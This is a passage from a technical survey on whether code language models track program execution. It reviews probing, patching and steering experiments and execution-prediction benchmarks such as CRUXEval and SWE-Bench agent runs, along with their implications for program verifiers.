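A variable's type is closer to what a verifier needs than its value at one moment. "i is always a whole number" covers every run, whereas "i is 3" describes one moment of one run. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, looked for types in two older code models, SantaCoder and CodeLlama. They generated the same small programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, with 90,000 examples of each. Every program contained two candidate functions that accepted different types, and a call such as y = f(n) with the function's name partly missing. The correct function was the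 one that accepted n's type.

Linear probes had to predict the type of the argument n, out of eight possible types, from the hidden state at the gap. In Python without annotations, the probes were right about 97% of the time for both SantaCoder and CodeLlama, against about 12.5% for control probes trained on random labels. Probes trained on this Python also worked on Java without retraining, with about 86% accuracy for SantaCoder and 60% for CodeLlama, so the models seem to encode types in a partly similar way in both languages. The task can be easy, though. In one example, the program sets n to 30328 just before the call, so the type is apparent from the number.

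The type of the *result* must be inferred, because it depends on which function fits. With annotations, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. Without them, accuracy was about 53% for SantaCoder and 57% for CodeLlama. Even these figures may overstate how well the models infer the type, because there were only two candidate functions, and a probe that recovered both result types and picked one at random would be right at least half the time. Probes that predicted which function fits did little better than chance on unannotated Python, at about 54% and 62% respectively.

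Misleading names caused further errors. Gorgone and Carcassi renamed each variable after a type it did not have, which does not change how a program runs. Accuracy on argument types in unannotated Python fell from about 97% to 74% for CodeLlama and to 89% for SantaCoder.

A related property is *nullability*, which is whether a variable may hold an empty value such as Python's None. Code that doesn't expect an empty value often crashes when it gets one. dmodel's *how language models understand nullability* reports that models could satisfy many of the Python type checker's local requirements before they could follow empty values across a whole program. A probe could recover nullability from the models' hidden states, and this signal developed as models got larger and trained for longer. The behavioural test used only 15 programs.

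Existing tools can determine many types and detect many values that might be empty, especially in annotated code. A model would help most where annotations are missing, but the result-type probes were weakest there.

### Coding agents in real repositories

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied coding agents working on real software. A coding agent is a language model that works in steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs by agents built on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The 1,231 tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, which require changes to existing projects. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

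After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that originally passed. They trained linear probes to predict each result from the hidden states between that edit and the next, and tested the probes on tasks not used in training.

They measured the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the code passes its tests than to a random moment when it fails them. For example, if a probe gives two passing moments 0.9 and 0.6 and two failing moments 0.7 and 0.2, it orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

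| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Broke a passing test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

(Each figure is for the best of the five layers they probed.)

When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels, the AUC dropped to about 0.50, which shows that the probes weren't just fitting noise. But shuffling destroys every connection between hidden states and labels, including those that have little to do with the program's behaviour.

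One such connection is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the code can't have fewer failing tests than at the start, the agent can't have broken anything, and the problem it is supposed to fix is still there. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit could therefore beat chance on three of the four properties.

Agents run tests as they work, and the results enter the text that the model processes. A probe could therefore also pick up the word "passed" or "failed" from an earlier step. Its predictions would then be accurate but would give a verifier no information that isn't already in the log.

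Task difficulty could also matter, because models succeed more often at easy tasks. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the prompt alone to predict whether a model's code would be correct, before there was any code to track. Keeping the test tasks separate prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks look like in general.

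The AUC for predicting whether code passes the tests rose from 0.59–0.66 at the first layer to 0.73–0.83 in the middle layers, so these probes probably rely on something the model computes. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other with fairly small losses, which rules out clues specific to one benchmark. However, the probes could still be relying on test output or difficulty, since those clues would carry over too.

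The parsing probes seem to detect more superficial features. For Qwen on SWE-Bench-Pro, the probe scored 0.73 at the first layer and only 0.74 at the best layer. The benchmark covers several programming languages, so the probe may partly be recognising the language. When Silva and colleagues tried the parsing probes on the other benchmark, scores fell close to chance, which they attribute to the benchmarks' very different rates of syntax errors.

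They also claim that the hidden states contain information about code the agent hasn't written yet. They trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests a given number of steps later, and call how far ahead this works the *latent programming horizon*. For Laguna, the AUC on the two benchmarks fell from about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current code to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead. It then fell more slowly, to about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps.

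The prediction horizon is probably less impressive than it sounds. Edits were rare, so the code was often the same 25 steps later, and so was its label. Jin and Rinard compared their predictions of future states with a baseline of no change, but Silva and colleagues compared theirs only with chance. Task difficulty would also produce the flat stretch after 25 steps, because it stays constant throughout a run. The probes may well be predicting whether the agent will succeed, without any information about the code it will write.

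A stricter experiment would compare different versions of the code within the same task, at moments when the agent had edited the code but not yet tested it. It would also train a second classifier on only the step number, the number of edits and the latest test result. If the probes still outperformed this classifier, that would be much stronger evidence that they track the program's behaviour.

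### From averages to a particular program

Even a well-controlled probe is a separate piece of software trained on the right answers. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe's success doesn't show that the model's own remaining layers can extract the same information.

A verifier could in principle use the probe even if the model doesn't use the information, but it would need to know when the probe is right. A probe that gives the correct type for 97% of arguments doesn't indicate whether the argument behind a bug is among the other 3%. The 97% also applies only to programs like those in the sample, and renaming the variables lowered it. Probing can establish that information about execution is present, on average, for the programs sampled, but this is much weaker than soundness for any particular program.

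## Intervention experiments that test whether models use that state

Jin and Rinard's control guards against a probe that computes the program state itself, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the state the probe recovers. Suppose a hidden state consisted of two numbers, one for s and one for i, and no later layer used the number for i. A probe would recover i perfectly, but changing that number would never change the model's answer. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and later layers respond strongly to some combinations of them and barely to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on models' internal mechanisms, gives this as one reason why an accurate probe doesn't reveal what drives a model's behaviour.

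To test whether a model uses the execution state it tracks, researchers change its hidden state while it runs and check whether the output changes. They may delete part of the hidden state, replace it with the same part from another run (*patching*), or push it in a chosen direction (*steering*). Any large enough change can disturb the output, so a fair test also needs random changes of the same size for comparison.

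In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of a model's hidden states to compare the information a probe reads with the information the model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, factual statements and told it to give the wrong true-or-false label for each. They broke its hidden states into thousands of components and ranked these by their weight in a truth probe and by their influence on the model's answer. Only 12 of the top 100 components were on both lists. Deleting components that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the components on one half of the data and deleted them on the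 other, so the components that mattered mainly to the probe also had some effect on the answers.

### Following a value through assignments

The same kind of test works on programs. The researchers behind *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* trained a small transformer, with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, on 450,000 programs that only assign values. A shortened example:

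```
b = 8
q = b
k = 5
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, which is 8. The actual programs had 17 lines. The model had to follow a chain of one to four assignments and ignore other chains, some of which branched off from the right one.

The model learned this in stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model picked up a shortcut, answering with the number on line 1 or, less reliably, line 2. The shortcut worked because the program generator tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top. Accuracy later passed 99.9%, whichever line held the answer.

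To find out how the trained model did it, the researchers ran each program again with a different starting value, such as 3 instead of 8, and saved the hidden states. They then ran the original program but replaced one hidden state with its saved counterpart. If the model now answered 3, that hidden state carried the value that determined the answer. Repeating this for each token and layer showed the route the value took.

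In programs that the shortcut couldn't solve, the value moved along the chain from the "8" in the first line to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and then to the question. The first move happened around layers 6 and 7, and the later ones happened in deeper layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, and one head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third moves. This suggests that the model had learned a reusable operation.

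The researchers compare the result to addressable memory, in which a computer finds a value by the address where it is stored. A transformer's *residual stream* is a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. At the end of a line such as "b = 8", one small part of this vector encoded the variable's name and another encoded its value. Swapping only those parts between runs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for values and 87.08% for names. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the encoded value determines the answer.

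This account is incomplete, though. In programs with four-step chains, the researchers could not trace the signal past the second step, even though the model nearly always answered correctly. When the answer was on line 1, the model usually still used the shortcut, copying the number directly to the end of the prompt in the first layer. The model therefore had two ways to reach a correct answer, and the answer alone didn't show which one it had used. A hidden state that affects the answer in one program may have no effect in another.

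### Readable long before it is usable

These programs only copied values. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also studied programs that compute them. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families, and tested sixteen open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every answer was a single digit, and each prompt ended just before the answer. The six-line program with n = 3 would fit this format because its answer is 6.

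At each layer, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which they call *availability*. They also tested whether the model's own later layers could decode the answer, by copying the hidden state into a second run whose prompt contained the question but not the code, then running the remaining layers. Because the question alone biased the model toward the digit 1, they subtracted the scores it produced without the copied state. They call the answer *ready* at the first layer where both tests succeed.

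In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an answer became ready an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first read it, or about 38% of the model's 28 layers. Across the sixteen models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of each model's depth.

The definition of readiness rules out a negative gap, which makes this result look stronger. The probe was correct at least as early as the run without code in only 74.2% of cases. Lucky early guesses by the probe could also widen the gap, but the average was still around ten layers when Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row.

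Readiness isn't necessary for a correct answer either, because in a normal run the later layers can still attend to the code. Of the main model's 8,255 runs that never reached readiness, 1,460 (17.7%) still ended with the right digit, compared with 10% for random guessing. A ready answer also doesn't work in every prompt. When the researchers copied the hidden state from the layer of readiness into a differently worded prompt, the model produced the right digit in 20% to 44% of cases, up from 3% to 18% for earlier layers.

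Chen and colleagues sort the runs into four outcomes:

- **Resolved:** the answer becomes ready, and the model gives it.
- **Overprocessed:** the answer becomes ready, but the model gives a different one.
- **Misresolved:** the answer never becomes ready, and the late layers settle on a wrong digit.
- **Unresolved:** the answer never becomes ready, and the late layers don't settle on any digit.

| Program family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
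|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Branches | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Loops | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| The same loops, unrolled | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

(These figures are for the main model. They leave out the 0.1% to 5.9% of programs in which the probe never found the answer.)

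The way the model failed depended on what made the program harder. Going from two arithmetic steps to four raised the overprocessed share, where the model reached the answer and then lost it, from 25.4% to 47.5%. Going from one level of function calls to three cut the resolved share from 61.1% to 2.5%, mostly because answers never became ready. Real software usually nests calls much more deeply than three levels.

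Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. For overprocessed runs, they mixed the ready hidden state back into the model two layers later, which corrected 47.8% of the answers on average. But it also spoiled correct answers. In arithmetic programs, it corrected 39.6% of the wrong answers and spoiled 40% of the right ones. For unresolved runs, they mixed the first readable hidden state into one of the last layers. This corrected 22% to 38% of the answers and left 84% to 100% of the correct ones intact. They didn't compare either repair with a random change of the same size, so some of the corrections may have come from the disturbance itself.

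### Why unrolling a loop makes it harder

Earlier work had found that models lose accuracy when a loop is unrolled into separate statements, and Chen and colleagues looked for the cause. One of their programs starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4` and runs the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times in a loop. The unrolled version contains that line four times. In both versions, the final value of `a` is 5.

The probe could read the answer at about the same layer in both forms, but the answer was less likely to become ready in unrolled programs. The researchers examined 107 pairs that, like this one, updated two variables together. The two runs in a pair looked much alike up to layer 21. Later layers added more support for the right digit in the loop version. Most of the extra support came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token's vector separately.

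To test this explanation, the researchers copied the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right digit's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The control experiment copied outputs from an unrelated program at layer 26 alone and corrected none. Copying the matching program's outputs at layer 26 alone, which is the fair comparison, corrected one. The late feed-forward outputs clearly affect the score, but the evidence that they explain the wrong answers is weak and comes from one model and one kind of loop.

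The unrolled version is easier for formal tools, so a model's difficulty with a program is a poor guide to how hard the program is to verify.

### Two kinds of chance

A single-digit answer also makes guessing easy, particularly if the digit already appears in the code. Consider a program that a model might see:

```
a = 4
b = 7
a = b
c = 2
```

The final value of a is 7. Someone who guessed at random among the ten digits would be right 10% of the time (*vocabulary chance*). Guessing among only the three values visible in the program would raise that to 33% (*present-values chance*), still without following any assignments. A probe with 33% accuracy would therefore be 3.3 times as good as vocabulary chance but no better than present-values chance. If there are V possible values and K of them appear in the prompt, the two baselines are 1/V and 1/K.

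Ravulapalli and Chadha applied both baselines to real Python functions from two standard sets of exercises. They ran the functions to get each variable's true final value, then tested whether probes could find that value when the models had answered wrongly. Vocabulary chance was 10% and present-values chance was about 31%. In three of the four code models, the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times vocabulary chance, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times present-values chance. For all four models, the difference from present-values chance was within the margin of error.

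The probes picked the true final value about twice as often as the most recent one (25% against 12%), so the models may still have held some information about execution. But a verifier can use a few lines of ordinary code to extract the values written in a program, so a probe is useful for verification only if it does better than that code.

A better test uses an answer that isn't in the prompt. For n = 3, the six-line program and its input contain the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but not 6. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested six models on Python programs whose answers didn't appear in the text. When the models answered wrongly, probes found the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times present-values chance. This is the paper's best evidence that models track computed values. But the probes never did better than the models' own scores for the possible answers. In 29% to 41% of cases, the right value was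 the model's second choice.

### A wrong answer may have lost nothing

When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the model lost the information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state contains it, and the model assigns these scores:

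| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the hidden state gets the correct answer every time. But the scores also contain this information, since the score for 1 is −2 for one correct answer and −1 for the other. The information is lost only when the model picks the answer with the highest score.

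In general, let Z be the correct answer, R the last hidden state, S the scores and Ẑ the model's answer. Write H(Z | X) for the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known. Because the model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

To show that the model lost information before producing its scores, researchers would have to compare R with S. Checking a probe against the model's answer only compares R with Ẑ.

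Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. The model had to recall which of six words the prompt had paired with a given name. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, a decoder that used the hidden state did no better than one that used the scores. But the two decoders were right only 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

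### Steering towards the decoded answer

The strongest evidence that models can use decoded information also comes from recalling pairs, not from running code. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) introduced a repair for cases where the probe and the model disagree. The repair pushes the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, then runs the remaining layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha later repeated this at different points in training. For comparison, they also pushed towards the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't know, and in a random direction.

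| Model and training step | Errors | Fixed by pushing towards the correct answer | Fixed by pushing towards the probe's answer | Fixed by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By the end of training, steering towards the probe's answer fixed 64% of the smaller model's errors, compared with 8% for random pushes. Steering also made some correct answers wrong, but the model's overall accuracy still rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. At training step 8,000, steering lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

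These repairs show that the later layers can respond to the information, but not that they use it in an ordinary run. The need for an intervention suggests that they often don't use it enough.

The method also did poorly on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the only specialised code model among the eight in the earlier paper. Ravulapalli and colleagues fixed 10% of its errors by steering towards the probe's answer and only 18% by steering towards the correct answer. The hidden state they changed had little influence on the model's answers, so even a perfect probe would have been of limited use.

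Two further results make it doubtful that the repairs would carry over to programs. First, when a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, probe accuracy on the model's errors fell to roughly chance among the values present. Programs replace values constantly, as lines 4 and 5 of the six-line program do on every pass. Second, one variant of the repair writes the probe's answer into the prompt before the question. In the pairing task, inserting a wrong answer lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, as expected if the content of the inserted answer matters. But when Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the same control on executed Python, wrong values fixed some errors in every model.

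The revised paper keeps the steering repairs and the weak results on executed Python. It drops an older plot because the authors had used their test data to choose which layer to show. They also report that they lack the code behind their results for a second model family, OLMo-2, and they haven't yet published the files behind the repair counts.

### What a verifier could assume about a decoded value

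A verifier could treat a decoded value only as a suggestion to check, because the probe may be wrong and the model may not have used the value.

Even a value that affects the model's answer may not come from tracking execution. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave 45 short Python functions misleading names or comments, for example by changing "even" to "odd". Four models often predicted the output that the name or comment suggested instead of the one the code produces. The researchers patched hidden states and found places where the conflicting information affected the answer. A probe at such a place might read a value that the model uses but the program never computes.

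Disagreement between a probe and a model could still be a useful warning. Ravulapalli and colleagues used it to predict which answers were wrong, and it raised the AUC by 0.079 over the model's confidence. But it had no clear advantage over a measure that needs no probe, which is how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible answers. Chen and colleagues built a similar warning score that doesn't require the correct answer. It separated resolved runs from the rest with an AUC of 0.85, but they didn't compare it with the model's confidence.

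Any such warning would also need checking whenever the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe on an OLMo model while the model was trained further on coding tasks. The probe's accuracy at recalling pairs fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered about half of the loss.

All these values belong to a single run. None of the experiments decoded a loop invariant such as "s equals 2i".

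## Tests of how well models predict execution

Probes and interventions require access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Researchers can test execution prediction on any model without this access, by asking it what a program will do and comparing the answer with a real run.

The usual test is CRUXEval, released in 2024. It has 800 short Python functions that an older language model wrote, each with an input and the output the function really returns. The model has to complete the last line of an item like this one:

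```
def f(nums, k):
    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x > k:
            total = total + x
    return total

assert f([4, 9, 2, 7], 3) == ??
```

The loop adds 4, 9 and 7 and skips 2, so `total` goes from 0 to 4, then 13, then 20. Only the exact answer counts, so a model that overlooked the condition would answer 22 and get no credit for the parts it got right.

### Near-perfect scores and new inputs

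*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 36%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, scored about 99%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the original test can no longer separate the leading ones.

The researchers then kept the functions and changed the inputs, adding ten new inputs for each of 684 functions.

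| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with all ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 33.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain functions. Its accuracy was 79.6%, and it got all ten inputs right for 56% of the functions. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so for only about 10%.

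Oddly, GPT-5.2 did much worse than the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suspect that compressing the smaller model made it more robust, but another of their results suggests that GPT-5.2 relied more on recall than on execution. When they reworded the prompt, its score on the original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, while its score on the new inputs fell only from 79.6% to 76.0%. It did much better only when both the input and the wording were the published ones. The researchers also left every model on its default settings, which may have allowed some models more reasoning than others.

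The rewording was meant to help models predict exceptions, the errors that stop a Python program. If the list in the example contained the text "9" instead of the number 9, the comparison with k would raise one. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception for 14.8% of inputs that raise exceptions, and Gemini 3 Pro for 48.6%. When the prompt mentioned exceptions and gave an example, they reached 80.6% and 98.2%. The low scores mostly reflect the standard prompt, which asks for a value, so a prompt meant to find crashes should ask about them explicitly.

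Longer runs were harder for most models. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run, such as whether to start another pass through a loop or whether x > k. The item above has eight. Average accuracy across the 14 models fell from 58.5% for runs with at most one decision to 33.7% for runs with more than 27, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

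A model that follows execution should give the same answer for two programs that behave identically. Spiess and colleagues rewrote the CRUXEval functions by swapping operands, reordering blocks, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and adding code that never runs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 95.8%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2% to 87.9%. Renaming the variables reduced both models' accuracy by less.

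Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) report far larger drops in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* One of their rewrites unrolls the last pass or two of a loop into separate statements. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programs from coding contests, this rewrite lowered Gemini 3's score from 100% to 29.6% and GPT-5.2's from 97.1% to 29.0%.

These drops probably don't show how much harder unrolling makes prediction. All nine models, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores after unrolling, on both LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the study counted the rest as failures. The study's scores on unmodified CRUXEval programs (86.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for Gemini 3) are also well below the 99% that Spiess and colleagues measured. Chen and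 colleagues' comparison of loops with their unrolled versions is better evidence that unrolling makes prediction harder, although it covers only small models.

In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's other, more informative experiment, experts read the explanation behind every correct answer on LiveCodeBench without knowing which model had written it. They found flawed reasoning behind 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small model, but 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The two strong models may have been trained on these programs, but their correct answers now usually come with correct explanations of how the program runs.

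### A model trained on execution traces

Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model was trained on execution traces as well as ordinary code. According to *CWM*, Meta traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with solutions to programming contests and the tests of over 21,000 software projects. The traces record local variables after each executed line, but not global variables or effects outside the program.

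At each step the model predicts which line runs next and what the local variables hold afterwards. For the second pass of the six-line program with n = 3, it would write something like this, with two dots for a value that hasn't changed:

| Line the model writes | Variables it predicts |
|---|---|
| `while i < n:` | n: .., i: .., s: .. |
| `i = i + 1` | n: .., i: 2, s: .. |
| `s = s + 2` | n: .., i: .., s: 4 |

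The model can also skip the trace and answer at once, or reason in ordinary language first. On CRUXEval the choice mattered a great deal:

| Way of answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |
| Full written trace | 87.7% |
| Immediate answer, ordinary prompt | 66.6% |
| Immediate answer, trace format | 58.1% |

The written traces averaged 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for the reasoning, but were less accurate. In a separate run, the model got 88.0% of the outputs right, and 96.9% of the states it predicted were exactly right.

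Meta also trained smaller models with and without the traces. In this comparison, training on traces improved the model's ability to predict execution but not its ability to repair software. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while the share of real software problems the model could fix on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Meta's trace training also gave no advantage on a more general question, when Meta asked models whether each of 230 small programs always stops. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size without that training, were both right about 94% of the time.

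### Why strings cause so many errors

Rahmani examined where the Code World Model's traces go wrong. The model scored 85.0% on CRUXEval output prediction and 91.4% on 723 runs of programs from HumanEval, a benchmark that normally tests code writing. Some runs failed only because the trace reached its limit of 8,000 tokens before the program finished. This happened in 0.8% of the CRUXEval runs and 4.1% of the HumanEval runs.

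Most of the other failures involved strings, which are pieces of text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the failures. On HumanEval they made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the failures.

To separate the effects of data type and program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions so that each worked on the result of the one before. The model was right 75% of the time with two string functions and 25% of the time with five. For seven other types of data, including lists, sets and whole-number arithmetic, it was right every time with five functions. But each type had only ten tests, and a model with a true accuracy of 74% would get all ten right about one time in 20.

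The model averaged 95.3% accuracy on single calls to the string functions, so if errors were independent, it should have been right about 79% of the time after five calls. Something about combining the calls made each step harder.

Rahmani attributes the errors to the way models divide text into tokens. The separator "-." on its own is a single token. But the string "a-.-.b" divides into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so the separator's token never appears, and the middle token contains the end of one separator and the start of the next. The model gave the wrong result for Python's `rsplit` method, which searches the string's characters for the separator and cuts at both places it occurs. Each string function can also change how the next string divides into tokens, which would explain why the errors grow so quickly.

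The explanation is plausible, but Rahmani didn't test it by changing the tokenizer. Rewriting the failed programs to show intermediate values, or to handle some strings one character at a time, raised the CRUXEval score to 90.4%, but raised the score for five nested string functions only from 25% to 28%. Since Rahmani rewrote only programs the model had already failed, these scores could not have gone down.

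### Losing the place and losing the values

A trace can go wrong because the model picks the wrong next line or because it works out the wrong values. Rahmani separated the two with programs that do nothing but rearrange variables. In one example, a, b and c start as 6, 6 and 8, and the first command changes them to 6, 8 and 6. The program's next command is

`a, b, c = b, a, c`

which should give 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote

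`a, b, c = c, a, b`

and predicted 6, 6 and 8. That is the right result for the command it wrote, but the program contains no such command at that point. Every later state then starts from the wrong values.

Wrong commands like this one ruined most of the long traces. Without help, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, but it was still 90% after 128 when the model was given the correct ones. The commands were all in the prompt, in order, so the errors came mostly from losing track of the position in the text.

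In straight-line code like this, an ordinary program could track which line the model is on. Branches are harder because the next line after `if x > k` depends on the value of x, so a model with the wrong value can take the wrong branch. If the program supplied the correct line, it would also reveal whether x was greater than k. The 90% result therefore shows that the model can update values reliably in straight-line code, but not that it could do so through thousands of branches.

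### Nine kinds of error

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes that four reasoning models from mid-2025 (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) made in predicting program execution. The study used 427 programs with 12 inputs each, including extreme values and inputs that should cause an error. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. The models failed roughly twice as often on extreme inputs as on ordinary ones.

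The researchers then read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and sorted the errors into nine categories. These are the totals for ordinary and extreme inputs:

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Counting down from −11 to 0 as if the loop would run |
| Misreporting the output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but writing "aaayyyaab" |
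| Skipping statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Not checking facts or logic | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Mistaking the length of a string |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging two different characters equal in a condition |
| Misjudging built-in functions | 55 | Trying to work out an MD5 hash by hand |
| Hallucination | 34 | Claiming a time-out in a program that finishes |

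Nearly half the errors were in computation, which ordinary code does reliably. For a sample of 439 of these, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote a line of Python for the calculation the model had got wrong, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the answers. However, the researchers already knew where each error was, and that information wouldn't be available in normal use. They also didn't report how many answers the models would have fixed when given only the correct part of their reasoning and a second try.

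### Invalid programs declared runnable

Verifiers often need to know only whether a program will hit an error. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether a model can predict this for programs in a small language resembling C. They made five broken versions of each of 491 valid programs, for example by adding a division by zero or an undeclared variable. They gave the model the full rules of the language and asked it whether each program would run and, if not, which rule it broke.

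The study covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best score was 99% on programs written by people (median length 19 lines) and about 90% on randomly generated programs (median length 786 lines).

Marinov and colleagues also changed the programming language's rules, as *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) had done earlier. In one version, the symbols for multiplication and division swap meanings, so `3045 * 0` is a division by zero. On the short programs, the score of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the strongest model overall, fell from 98–99% to 71–77%. The model seems to have relied partly on the symbols' usual meanings, even though it was given the new rules.

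The most common mistake was to declare a broken program runnable. On programs that another model had translated from C++, this accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen's 822 errors. But five-sixths of the test programs were broken, so the model had far more chances to pass a broken program than to reject a working one. It declared about 14% of the broken programs runnable. The error count also combines tests under normal and altered rules. The model was 97–98% accurate under the normal rules, so only about 50 of the 822 errors can have come from those tests.

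On the long generated programs, by contrast, the three strongest models wrongly rejected 35% to 46% of the valid programs and passed 8% to 30% of the broken ones, again with normal and altered rules pooled. Such a model would give a verifier many false alarms and still miss errors.

### Real repositories and long runs

All these programs are self-contained, but *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 480 questions about 12 real Python projects, the largest with 760,000 lines of code. The median question concerned a run with about 3,900 executed lines and 603 function calls. The models could search and read the code but not run it. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly, though newer models may well do better.

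| GPT-5.4's accuracy on | One test | Several tests |
|---|---|---|
| Properties that always hold | not asked | 81.0% |
| The path through one function | 69.6% | 28.0% |
| Exceptions | 64.3% | 45.5% |
| Program state | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| Loops | 28.6% | 53.8% |
| Calls between functions | 25.6% | 15.0% |
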